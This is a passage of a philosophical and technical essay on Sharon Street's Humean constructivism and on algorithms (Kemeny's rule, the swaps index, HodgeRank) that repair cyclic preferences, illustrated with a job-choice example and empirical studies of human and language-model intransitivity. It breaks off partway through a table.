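# Repairing incoherent preferences by computer, and whether the result is the person's own

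## What follows from a person's own values, and what repair means

Humean constructivism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what makes claims about reasons, duties and values true. The philosopher Sharon Street set it out in papers from 2008 onwards. On her account, what a person has reason to do depends on their own values and the ordinary facts of their situation. People can still be wrong about their reasons, because they get facts wrong and because their values often conflict. Researchers have written computer procedures that find and remove conflicts among a person's preferences, judgments and principles. This raises the question of whether the corrected set is still the person's own, or whether the procedure's designer has decided part of it for them.

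### Truth within a standpoint

A normative claim is a claim about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. Realists think some normative claims are true regardless of what anyone values, and constructivists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011, revised November 2025) defines constructivism as the view that any normative truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice.

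Street's version begins with the individual. According to *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025), she holds that things are valuable because people value them, rather than the other way round. For her, to value something is to judge that some fact counts in favour of some response, as when a person takes a friend's illness as a reason to visit. A person's standpoint is the set of all their values and judgments about reasons.

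Street's 2008 paper defines a reason by reference only to this standpoint. On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact X is a reason for a person A to do Y when the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". By 2010 Street was using entailment instead of scrutiny, so that a normative claim is true for someone when it follows from within their practical standpoint.

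Street's example is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else and sees no reason to buy a calculator. A calculator would help her add up the counts from previous days, so according to Street, Ann does have reason to buy one. This conclusion rests on Ann's own value and a fact about calculators that she has overlooked, so nobody needs to show that counting grass is worth doing.

It is not clear that the conclusion strictly follows. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, point out that when Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself or her reasons. Her deliberation ends in an intention, "to buy a calculator". The sentence "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" is a claim about Ann, and no rule of practical reasoning leads her to it from her plan to count grass. They propose an amendment under which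 "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true when the intention to buy one follows from her plans and beliefs. The intention follows when she buys a calculator in every possible situation in which her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans.

This makes the example precise, but the test succeeds only if Ann needs a calculator for the counting and is able to buy one. Most goals can be reached in several ways. Someone who wants to reach Amarillo could walk, hitchhike, take the bus or drive, so none of these follows from the wish to get there. For such cases Schwartz and Velasco suggest a ranking function, which takes the person's attitudes and a list of options and returns the options in order, for example by counting how many of the person's strong values bear on each. This is a bigger step than it may seem, because the rule for counting the traveller's values comes from a philosopher rather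 than the traveller.

### Being wrong by one's own lights

Street allows two ways of being mistaken about one's reasons, the simpler of which is not knowing a relevant fact. She imagines an organism that values only its own survival and comes across a plant it does not know is poisonous. It has a reason not to eat the plant, whether or not it ever learns about the poison. An organism that values only its own death has a reason to eat the same plant. Neither organism is mistaken in what it values, because each has only one value and so no other value to judge it by.

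Because a person has many values, a further kind of mistake is possible, in which one judgment fails when the person examines it from the standpoint of the rest. This examination requires rules, which creates a problem for Street. If the rules were normative truths in their own right, some normative truths would hold independently of anyone's standpoint, which she denies. She therefore treats the rules as part of what judging is. Greif gives the example of Joe, who says that he absolutely must be home before midnight and knows that only the last train will get him there, but says that he has no reason whatever to catch it. On Street's account, Joe has failed to make a judgment at all, rather than broken a law of reason, much as a "parent" without children fails to be a parent.

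*Applications in Metaethics*, a 2013 seminar handout, identifies a gap in this argument. Even if the rules show that, by Ann's own lights, she has a reason to buy a calculator, it does not follow that she actually has one. Suppose Ann judges that Ben must count grass. By Ann's lights, Ben then has a reason to buy a calculator, but her opinion does not give him one. The handout argues that only a substantive normative assumption can explain why a person's own judgments settle their reasons when another person's do not.

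The objection seems right, and it counts against Street's claim to have assumed nothing normative. But it does not undermine the phrase "by her own lights", which is all we need to ask whether a corrected set of values is still Ann's. A realist, who thinks that Ann's reasons do not depend on her values, can ask this too.

The hardest consequence of Street's position concerns people whose values are consistent and terrible. An ideally coherent Caligula is an imagined version of the Roman emperor who values torturing others for fun, is right about every relevant fact and has no values that conflict with the torture. According to Guardo, Humean constructivists accept that such a person is possible and would have conclusive reasons to torture. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes this as the familiar complaint that constructivists allow people too many reasons,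 and cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who raised it in 1999. The article also notes the opposite worry, that someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even when they could do it without any sacrifice, may have no reason to on this view.

Street accepts the result because, on her view, Caligula could be mistaken only by the standards in his own standpoint, and the example stipulates that none of them condemns what he does. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard try to avoid the result by arguing that certain moral judgments are true from every possible standpoint, including Caligula's. Street replies that people's reasons resemble one another only as far as their starting values and circumstances do, and she attributes the resemblance to a shared human nature. An actual cruel person will usually hold other values, and those may well condemn the cruelty.

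Many readers will take Caligula as enough reason to reject the view. His case also shows a limit to what making values coherent can do. His values did not conflict with one another, so a procedure that turned them into kind ones would have replaced them with somebody else's.

### Three kinds of conflict

Attitudes are the parts of a standpoint that a person can revise. An attitude may be a comparison ("I prefer this job to that one"), a judgment about a particular case, or a principle. Attitudes can conflict in at least three ways, which differ in how much is needed to produce the conflict.

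One is the conflict between having an end and refusing the means it requires. Ann has this conflict if she wants to keep her totals, learns that she cannot do so without a calculator, and still sees no reason to buy one.

Another conflict is between a principle and a verdict. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, quotes Street's general claim that a person who judges that only facts of a certain kind are reasons for an action cannot, in full awareness, also judge that a fact is a reason for it while recognising that the fact is not of that kind. For example, a manager might hold that only the quality of someone's work is a reason to promote them, but then decide that a colleague's thirty years of service are a reason to promote him. She can give up the verdict or qualify the principle. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for the state a person reaches by adjusting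 principles and verdicts to one another until they agree.

The last is a cycle among comparisons, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No two of these comparisons contradict each other, and each may look sensible alone. The three conflict only if preferences must be transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The rules that Greif and Sankaran draw from Street concern means, outright contradiction and the scope of principles, and don't include transitivity. So showing that a person with cyclic preferences is wrong by their own standards takes a separate argument, whereas Ann's error follows directly from what Street thinks judging is.

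On Street's account, people who knowingly hold contradictory judgments are not judging at all, so they have no judgments on the matter from which reasons could follow. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* illustrates the problem with a diner who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. Both dishes are pleasant, filling and cheap. Neither of her judgments counts as genuine, so on Street's view she seems to have no reason to order either dish. This is hard to believe, since one would expect her to have some reason to order each.

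The diner's trouble arises because she is aware of both judgments at once. People are seldom aware of all their comparisons at once, and someone who made three of them on three different days really did make all three. Street's condition of full awareness therefore leaves many real conflicts for a procedure to find.

### Repair, tracking and imposing

A repair is a procedure that takes a conflicting set of attitudes and returns one without the conflict. Formally, given a list of rules that define what counts as a conflict, it is a function *R* that takes a set of attitudes *S* and returns a set *R*(*S*) that breaks none of the rules.

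Even a function that discards every attitude and returns the empty set satisfies the definition, since an empty set contains no conflicts. So does a function that returns the same coherent, admirable list of values for everybody. Coherent output is therefore no evidence that the output belongs to the person, and a designer who wants it to belong to them has to add conditions, such as keeping as much of *S* as possible.

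Conditions like these narrow the choice but don't always settle it. Ann can become coherent either by agreeing to buy a calculator or by ceasing to value the counting. Street's example appears to have one answer only because Ann values counting grass *above all else*. Suppose instead that she counts grass to pass the time and hates machines. Her preferences still conflict under the rule about means and ends, but the natural way out is now to give up the counting. Street decides which judgment should change by ranking judgments according to how deeply the person holds them.

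A function returns an output for every input in its domain, even when nothing the person accepts favours one revision over another. In those cases something else determines the output, often a line of code that breaks ties. A repair tracks the person's standpoint when something they already accept settles each revision. It imposes when only a choice by the procedure's designer settles a revision. If a program tells the original Ann to buy a calculator, it tracks, since her own ranking decides the matter. If it deletes her interest in grass because the programmer finds the hobby pointless, it imposes. It also imposes if it deletes whichever attitude she typed in last, unless she regards her later statements as less reliable.

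If a person sees the repaired preferences and likes them, that approval is a new attitude, formed after the repair. It may be a good reason to adopt the result, but it does not show that the person's earlier attitudes required it.

Even a sound repair procedure needs such a test, because following the procedure does not make the result correct. Greif compares Street's construction of reasons with John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a series of fair bets makes the final distribution of money fair, whatever it turns out to be. If repair worked the same way, its output would be correct by definition, and nobody could accuse a designer of imposing anything. But Street can borrow from Rawls only because she claims that her rules are part of valuing itself, so that anyone who values is already subject to them. A rule for breaking ties is not part of valuing in this way. Greif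 also stresses that construction in Street's sense is not a process in anyone's head, since people have the reasons that follow from their standpoint even if nobody ever works them out. On Street's view, there is therefore often a correct answer for a computer to find, and the computer can get it wrong.

### Lena's three job offers

Lena has three job offers. Offer A pays the most, B is the most interesting, and C is nearest her family. Someone asks her ten times which offer in each pair she prefers.

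| Pair | Lena's ten choices |
|---|---|
| A or B | A nine times, B once |
| B or C | B six times, C four times |
| C or A | C seven times, A three times |

More often than not, Lena chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so her preferences form a cycle. She may still have all her facts right. She may care about money, interest and family, with a different one mattering most in each comparison.

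Reversing any one of Lena's three preferences makes them consistent, but each reversal puts a different offer first. Giving up her preference for C over A leaves A at the top, giving up A over B leaves B, and giving up B over C leaves C. Choosing which preference to revise therefore means choosing a job. The tallies record only how often Lena chose each offer. Nine answers out of ten suggest a firmer preference than six out of ten, but using the tallies to make the choice requires a further premise, that the less frequent preference should give way. A repair that relies on this premise tracks Lena's standpoint if she accepts it, but imposes on her if only the programmer does, even when the result is the job she would have taken anyway.

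## When inconsistent answers are a fault to be repaired

Lena's choices among her job offers form a cycle, but this does not show that she holds three conflicting preferences. She may have answered carelessly, or wanted different things on different days. The questions may have left out something she cares about, or forced her to pick an offer when she had no preference. In such cases, deleting one of her answers does not resolve a real conflict between her preferences.

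### Four checks

The simplest check for inconsistency is to ask the same question twice. If someone picks one option on Monday and the other on Thursday, at least one answer is a poor guide to what they generally prefer, though asking twice cannot show which. People who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer, so researchers hide the repeats among other questions and change the layout.

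Rewording a question or swapping the order of the options can show that an answer depended on something irrelevant. If Lena picks whichever job is listed first, and agrees that this is no reason to take a job, she has reason by her own standards to reject those answers. Her agreement is necessary because two wordings that look equivalent to a researcher may mean different things to her.

A search for cycles needs at least three options and a comparison of each pair. It can find a conflict even when the person gives the same answers every time, but the number of cycles is a poor measure of how serious the conflict is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who compares 102 objects, numbered from 0 to 101, and prefers the higher number in every pair except one. The answers contain one cycle if the exception is a preference for 0 over 2,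 but 100 cycles if it is a preference for 0 over 101. In both cases, reversing that one answer removes every cycle.

With many options, the count of cyclic triples may not distinguish a systematic pattern from chance. A person who tosses a coin for every pair produces cycles in a quarter of all triples, on average. Tversky (1969) in *Intransitivity of Preferences* gives the largest possible share of cyclic triples among *k* options as (*k* + 1)/4(*k* − 2), which also approaches a quarter as *k* grows. He concluded that asking many times about a few well-chosen options is better.

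The last check compares a person's principles with their verdicts. It suits Humean constructivism well, because the person supplies the standard. After Tversky's experiments, the vast majority of participants said that people's preferences are and should be transitive, although many had just made cyclic choices. One student who saw his own cycles said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained a rule that would produce such choices, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. He accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it, so the check revealed a conflict but did not show whether he should revise his principle or his verdicts.

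### Random error

Suppose a person has one fixed ranking, but random error sometimes disturbs their choices. Errors should be most common between options that are close together. If the person ranks A above B and B above C, then A and C are furthest apart and should be the easiest to tell apart. Strong stochastic transitivity states this as an inequality. Writing P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B:

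if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ max[P(A,B), P(B,C)].

As Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, this holds in every model that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent random noise of the same kind to each score. Lena chose A over B nine times in ten and B over C six times in ten, so she should choose A over C at least nine times in ten, but she did so only three times. She also fails weak stochastic transitivity, which here requires only that she choose A over C at least half the time.

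A person can fail both conditions and still have a transitive ranking at every moment. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student called Jim repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays.

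A different test allows for rankings that change like this. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If all of a person's answers come from rankings, then P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) cannot exceed 2, however often the ranking changes. When the person must always choose, this is the same as the triangle inequality, P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1. The table includes Bob, another student in the same example, whose adviser looks more consistent than Jim's.

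| | Lena | Jim's adviser | Bob's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A,B) | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| P(B,C) | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| P(A,C) | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | fails | fails | holds |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | fails | fails | fails |
| P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) | 1.2 (fails) | 1.0 (holds) | 1.1 (fails) |

Bob's adviser has no majority cycle, but no mixture of rankings could produce those probabilities. There is nothing wrong with the preferences of Jim's adviser, even though she has a cycle, and a procedure that replaced it with one ranking would send Jim to the wrong building on two days out of three.

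Lena also fails the triangle inequality, but she gave only ten answers per pair. She chose in the direction of the cycle in 22 of her 30 answers. Someone who gave 30 independent answers with the same probabilities as Jim's adviser would have about a 29% chance of choosing that way at least 22 times. Her tallies are therefore weak evidence that she has cyclic preferences at any one moment.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

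Tversky wanted to produce cycles that random error could not explain. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step along the series lowered the payoff by 25 cents and raised the probability by 1/24. Participants saw the payoff as a number and the probability as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the higher probability when they were far apart.

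Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this pattern in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five of them.

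Regenwetter and colleagues object that Tversky's test used the wrong statistical distribution, as Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985. They also object that people like Jim's adviser can violate weak stochastic transitivity. They reanalysed Tversky's data with the triangle inequalities. Six participants violated at least one inequality, but only one participant did so by more than chance could easily explain. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles. Two of the 54 data sets showed significant violations, both from the same student. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce two or three.

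Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. This is compatible with the reanalysis, since people whose rankings change can violate that condition and still satisfy the triangle inequalities.

The reanalysis shows that changing rankings could explain most of these choices, which is weaker than showing that they do. One of Tversky's participants said he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Anyone who applies that rule in a single afternoon can end up in a cycle without making an error or changing their mind. Tversky describes a similar case in which a car buyer keeps adding accessories because each costs little compared with the car. The price rises from $2,089 to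 $2,593, and the buyer then decides the extras aren't worth $504 and prefers the basic model.

If the buyer accepts transitivity, this is a conflict by his own standards. But Tversky doubted that such behaviour is always irrational, because ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives good results. The buyer might agree, and keep the rule for everyday purchases but overrule it for cars.

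### Answers that change between sessions

Some answers vary because the person's preferences have changed, not because of a slip or a conflict. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulate three separate sources of inconsistent answers in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. A person may answer erratically when two options are nearly equal, weigh the considerations differently from one answer to the next, or start with one set of preferences and later settle on another.

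Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much people's answers to moral questions vary. They asked people online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these decisions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the sides of the screen and the order of the details shuffled. The researchers meant three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

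The larger of their two studies described patients by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, their working hours after the transplant and their weight. It recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave enough answers. The smaller study recruited 30 and analysed 19. For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it ranges from 50% to 100%.

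In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people in that study answered all six pairs the same way every time. In the smaller study, only one pair divided people as much as the researchers had intended, and its stability was 90%. The abstract reports instability of 10% to 18% on controversial pairs, but no pair in the results tables is much above 14%.

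If someone's answers to a pair are 86% stable, two answers picked at random from different occasions will disagree about 24% of the time. A survey that asks each question once cannot detect this disagreement.

The inconsistency seems to come more from the difficulty of the choices than from carelessness. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. In the larger study, participants were also asked to confirm each decision, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. To measure difficulty, the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail about the patients, and used those weights to score both patients in a pair. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the answers tended to be, with a correlation of 0.43 between score difference and stability on the controversial pairs.

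These figures do not distinguish error from change, because the stability measure ignores the order of the answers. Someone who favours one patient throughout the first week and the other throughout the second scores 50%, as does someone who alternates. Boerstler and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. For a simulated person who always followed the same rule, agreement was 89%.

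The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next. They may be right, but the simulated person never made an error. Random error would also make a real person's models agree less often, so the gap alone does not show that anyone's values changed.

A repair procedure would have to treat errors and changes of mind differently. If the answers vary because of error, collecting more of them helps, since errors tend to cancel out when averaged. If the person has changed their mind, averaging old answers with new ones produces a position they may never have held, so the procedure should ask them which view they hold now.

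### Options described too coarsely

The philosopher John Broome discusses a traveller called Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could be climbing.

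Maurice's preferences form a cycle if his options are listed as Rome, mountaineering and staying at home. He can reply that he has four options, because staying at home is restful if he has turned down Rome but cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering. His ranking, from best to worst, is then restful home, Rome, mountaineering and cowardly home, so the cycle disappears. Regret can split an option in the same way, if it hurts to have one thing after passing up another.

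The objection is that this defence works for everyone. Whenever someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can divide A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C", and the options can then be ranked in order. If people may always describe options this finely, nobody can violate transitivity, and requiring it has no effect.

Broome replies that two options are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the day of the week someone made the offer normally isn't. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, but only if we add a standard for which preferences are reasonable.

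In *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this against people who want preferences to be consistent but accept no other rational standard for them. Humean constructivists are an obvious target, but they can answer that Maurice's own values decide whether the two ways of staying at home differ. Broome objects to this kind of answer that no situation offers Maurice both, so none of his choices could confirm that he prefers one.

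The difficulty is serious for a program that has only a person's choices to work from, but less so for a constructivist, because a person's standpoint also includes judgments about reasons. If Maurice thinks other people are cowardly when they stay at home from the same motive, that is evidence that the distinction is his own and not invented to escape a cycle. This evidence will sometimes be missing, and then whether there is a conflict depends on how the options are described.

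Before a repair procedure looks for conflicts, the programmer has to decide whether staying at home is the same option in both comparisons. Recording it as one option assumes that cowardice makes no difference to Maurice, and any repair that follows imposes that assumption on him. But if the programmer splits an option in two whenever a cycle appears, no cycle will ever count as a conflict. Asking Maurice whether the two ways of staying at home differ, and why, at least gives him a chance to settle the question by his own judgment.

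### Pairs that a person cannot rank

Experiments such as Tversky's do not let participants answer "neither". Regenwetter and colleagues argue that this adds assumptions to the data, because it treats every answer as a strict preference even when the person had none. Someone with no preference among three options can produce a cycle just by picking at random.

A person with no preference between two options may be indifferent, in which case a small improvement to either should settle the choice. Or the person may be unable to rank them. Lena, for example, can't rank a job with interesting work against one near her family, and an extra £100 a year for either job leaves her just as undecided.

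Lena may have been guessing when she chose B over C six times out of ten and C over A seven times out of ten. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time, and seven or more about 17%. If she was guessing both times, her only preference is for A over B, and there is no inconsistency to repair.

Letting her say "I can't rank these" would not remove every conflict, however. Suppose she cannot rank B and C but firmly prefers C to A and A to B. Transitivity requires her to prefer C to B, so a milder conflict remains. She may be able to resolve it by noticing that her other two preferences support C.

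If she really cannot rank C against either of the other offers, a program that returns a complete ranking has to impose a position for C that nothing in her standpoint settles. Ranking A above B and leaving C unranked would reflect her standpoint better, though she still has to take one of the jobs. Boerstler and colleagues make the related point that someone allocating a kidney may be indifferent between two patients even though the patients themselves care who receives it.

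### Cycles in pooled answers

When researchers combine several people's answers, the result can contain a cycle that none of those people has. This happens if three people each hold a different one of the three rankings that Jim's adviser had on different days, since two of the three then support each preference in the cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. Each voter is consistent, so a procedure that removes the cycle settles a disagreement between people rather than correcting anyone's mistake.

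Such cycles need not be rare. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) modelled how people rank a language model's answers. They assumed that each person ranks the answers without ties, and that the ranking is random but tends to favour the more popular answers. Under these assumptions, with at least three people, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

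Chawla and colleagues asked whether something similar happens inside a single language model. They had seven models compare pairs of items in four tasks. Two tasks required judgments about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The other two were factual, about which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders.

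In nearly every combination of model and task, the models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single ranking with random noise could explain. Significant violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

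The researchers then compared two explanations by how well they predicted choices. The simpler one gives each item a single score, and the chance of choosing one item over another depends on the gap between their scores. The other allows up to five sets of scores. For each choice, the mixture first picks set *k* with probability π<sub>*k*</sub>, and then chooses item *i* over item *j* with probability

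α<sub>*k*</sub>/2 + (1 − α<sub>*k*</sub>) σ(θ<sub>*ik*</sub> − θ<sub>*jk*</sub>).

Here θ<sub>*ik*</sub> is the score of item *i* in set *k*, and σ turns a gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers included α<sub>*k*</sub>, the chance of a random pick, because language models often either decline to choose or state that they are picking at random.

Chawla and colleagues fitted both explanations to four-fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The mixture predicted the remaining choices at least as well in most cases. Its advantage was largest for the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities. This is good evidence that one ranking with noise is often too simple for these models, but weaker evidence that each set of scores is a separate system of values. For instance, the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices placed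 Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings and 41st in the dominant one. A city's population is a matter of fact, so these orderings reflect confusion rather than different values. The researchers also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings.

The study also analysed human answers about the runaway car and found three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, mostly spares children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, spares doctors and executives. But these answers came from many people, who may each hold only one ordering and simply disagree.

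There is less evidence about individuals. Regenwetter and colleagues showed that most people's choices among gambles are compatible with several rankings, but did not test whether several rankings predict a person's choices better than one ranking with noise. The method used on language models would be hard to apply to a person because it requires so many questions. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and asking about each pair in four wordings and both orders takes 9,800 questions, even if none is repeated. The students in Regenwetter's experiment made 818 choices each. A person who answered 9,800 questions might also change their mind along the way.

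## Repairing a set of comparisons with the least change

Suppose Lena's cycle is a real conflict, she accepts transitivity, and she wants to remove the cycle. A natural rule is to change her preferences as little as possible. Algorithms that follow this rule measure change in different ways, and two standard ones rank different jobs first.

Most of them use margins. The margin on a pair is the number of answers for the more popular option minus the number for the other. Lena's margins are 8 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 4 for C over A.

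### Reversing preferences

In a graph of the preferences, each offer is a point, and an arrow runs from the preferred offer to the other one in each pair. A loop of arrows is a cycle in the preferences. A minimum feedback arc set is a smallest set of arrows whose reversal leaves no loops. Lena's three arrows form one loop, and reversing any one of them breaks it, so the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB tie at one reversal each.

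The usual way to break the tie is to weight each arrow by its margin and reverse the lightest. Kemeny's rule, which comes from voting theory, gets the same result by counting individual answers. For each possible ranking *r*, it computes

K(*r*) = Σ *n*<sub>*ji*</sub>, summed over all pairs in which *r* places *i* above *j*,

where *n*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the number of times the person chose *j* over *i*. The rule selects the ranking with the lowest total, which is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. Lena's three offers have six possible rankings.

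| Ranking, best first | Majority preferences reversed | Total margin reversed | Answers contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 12 | 20 |

The last two columns always give the same order. Every ranking contradicts at least eight of Lena's answers, because her answers were split on every pair. Reversing a preference with a margin of 2 contradicts two more. Kemeny's rule puts C first, so Lena should take the job near her family.

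The rule counts every answer equally, so the result depends on how often the interviewer asks about each pair. If the interviewer had asked Lena about B and C a hundred times and she had still chosen B 60% of the time, that margin would be 20 instead of 2. The lightest preference would then be C over A, and job A would rank first. Using percentages instead of counts prevents this, but it treats six answers out of ten as evidence just as strong as sixty out of a hundred.

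Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty in more than two quintillion. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) notes that finding a Kemeny ranking or a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. With many options, a program may have to return a ranking that is only nearly the closest.

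### Choices from longer lists

In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed keeping the largest set of a person's choices that fits a single ranking. When every choice is between two options, this is equivalent to Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. The ranking CAB fits 20 of Lena's 30 answers and no other ranking fits more, so the method discards the other ten.

The two ideas come apart when people choose from longer lists. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, define a swaps index that also takes account of how bad each choice was:

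I(*f*) = min<sub>*P*</sub> Σ *f*(*M*, *a*) · |{*x* in *M* : *x P a*}|.

Here *f*(*M*, *a*) is the share of all observations in which the person faced the list *M* and chose *a*. The second factor is the number of options in *M* that the ranking *P* places above *a*, each of which would have to swap places with *a* to make *a* the best choice. Picking the worst of five options adds four swaps, while picking the second best adds one. Houtman and Maks's method counts either choice as one discarded observation.

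Suppose Lena also chooses from all three offers together, three times, and picks B each time. Under CAB each of these choices costs two swaps, which raises the total from 10 to 16. Under ABC each costs one, which raises the total from 12 to 15. ABC now has the fewest swaps, so Lena's three choices of B have moved A to the top. Houtman and Maks's method adds one to each total for each choice of B, giving 13 for CAB and 15 for ABC, so C stays first.

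Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) treat the ranking with the fewest swaps as the person's welfare ranking, meaning the order of the options from best to worst for that person. Their main argument is a proof that if someone has one true ranking but makes mistakes, the true ranking minimises the number of swaps under one condition. For any two options, the person must choose the better one at least as often as the worse one, counting all the lists that contain both. Several common models of error meet this condition, including random noise in how the person values each option and occasionally choosing an option by accident. Lu and Netzer, in *The swaps index for consumer choice*, extend the result to shoppers with infinitely many possible purchases, under a further condition.

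The proof does not cover a real cycle. When all the lists are pairs, it applies only if the true ranking agrees with the majority of answers on every pair, and no ranking agrees with all three of Lena's majorities. If her cycle arose by chance because she was asked only ten times, the swaps index is a sensible way to estimate the ranking behind it. If the cycle is real, there is no true ranking to recover, and the proof gives no reason to prefer CAB.

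Apesteguia and Ballester also show that seven conditions single out their index, up to a change of scale. One of these, neutrality, requires that renaming the options makes no difference, so the index would treat Lena's tallies the same way if A, B and C were brands of jam. This seems fair for a general measure of inconsistency. But if Lena thinks that her comparison between pay and family matters more than the other two, a neutral index cannot take this into account, and a Humean constructivist would want to use it. Apesteguia and Ballester also propose a version without neutrality, although someone then has to supply the weights.

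Other economists have proposed more cautious rankings. Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never chose the second when the first was available. In every pair, Lena chose each offer at least once, so this method leaves all three unranked. Nishimura's "transitive core" ranks *x* above *y* only if *x* does at least as well as *y* against every other option. A beats B, but B beats C and A does not, so A is not ranked above B. The other two preferences fail the same way.

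These two methods don't impose an order on Lena, but they don't help her choose a job either. The swaps index always returns a ranking and a number that can serve as a warning. For Lena this number is 10/30, or one third. The highest possible value for pairs is one half, because any answer that contradicts a ranking agrees with the reverse ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester say that a high value may be a reason to be more cautious about the person's welfare, for instance by judging only the options where the conflicts are milder.

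### Giving each option a score

Another approach gives each option a score and makes the gaps between scores match the margins as closely as possible. Jiang and colleagues do this by least squares, in a method now known as HodgeRank. If *Y*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the margin for *i* over *j*, negative when *j* wins, the scores *s* minimise

Σ *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> (*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s*<sub>*j*</sub> − *Y*<sub>*ij*</sub>)²,

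where *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the solution is simple. Add up each option's margins, counting defeats as negative, and divide by the number of options:

- A: (8 − 4)/3 = 4/3
- B: (2 − 8)/3 = −2
- C: (4 − 2)/3 = 2/3

The order is A, C, B, so Lena should take the job that pays the most. Kemeny's rule ranked the job near her family first, using the same answers.

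HodgeRank also measures the inconsistency that the scores leave out. For three options, Jiang and colleagues add the margins around the loop, which for Lena gives 8 + 2 + 4 = 14. The differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, so no set of scores can account for any of this 14. Least squares divides it equally among the three pairs.

| Pair | Lena's margin | Gap between scores | Cyclic remainder |
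|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 10/3 | 14/3 |
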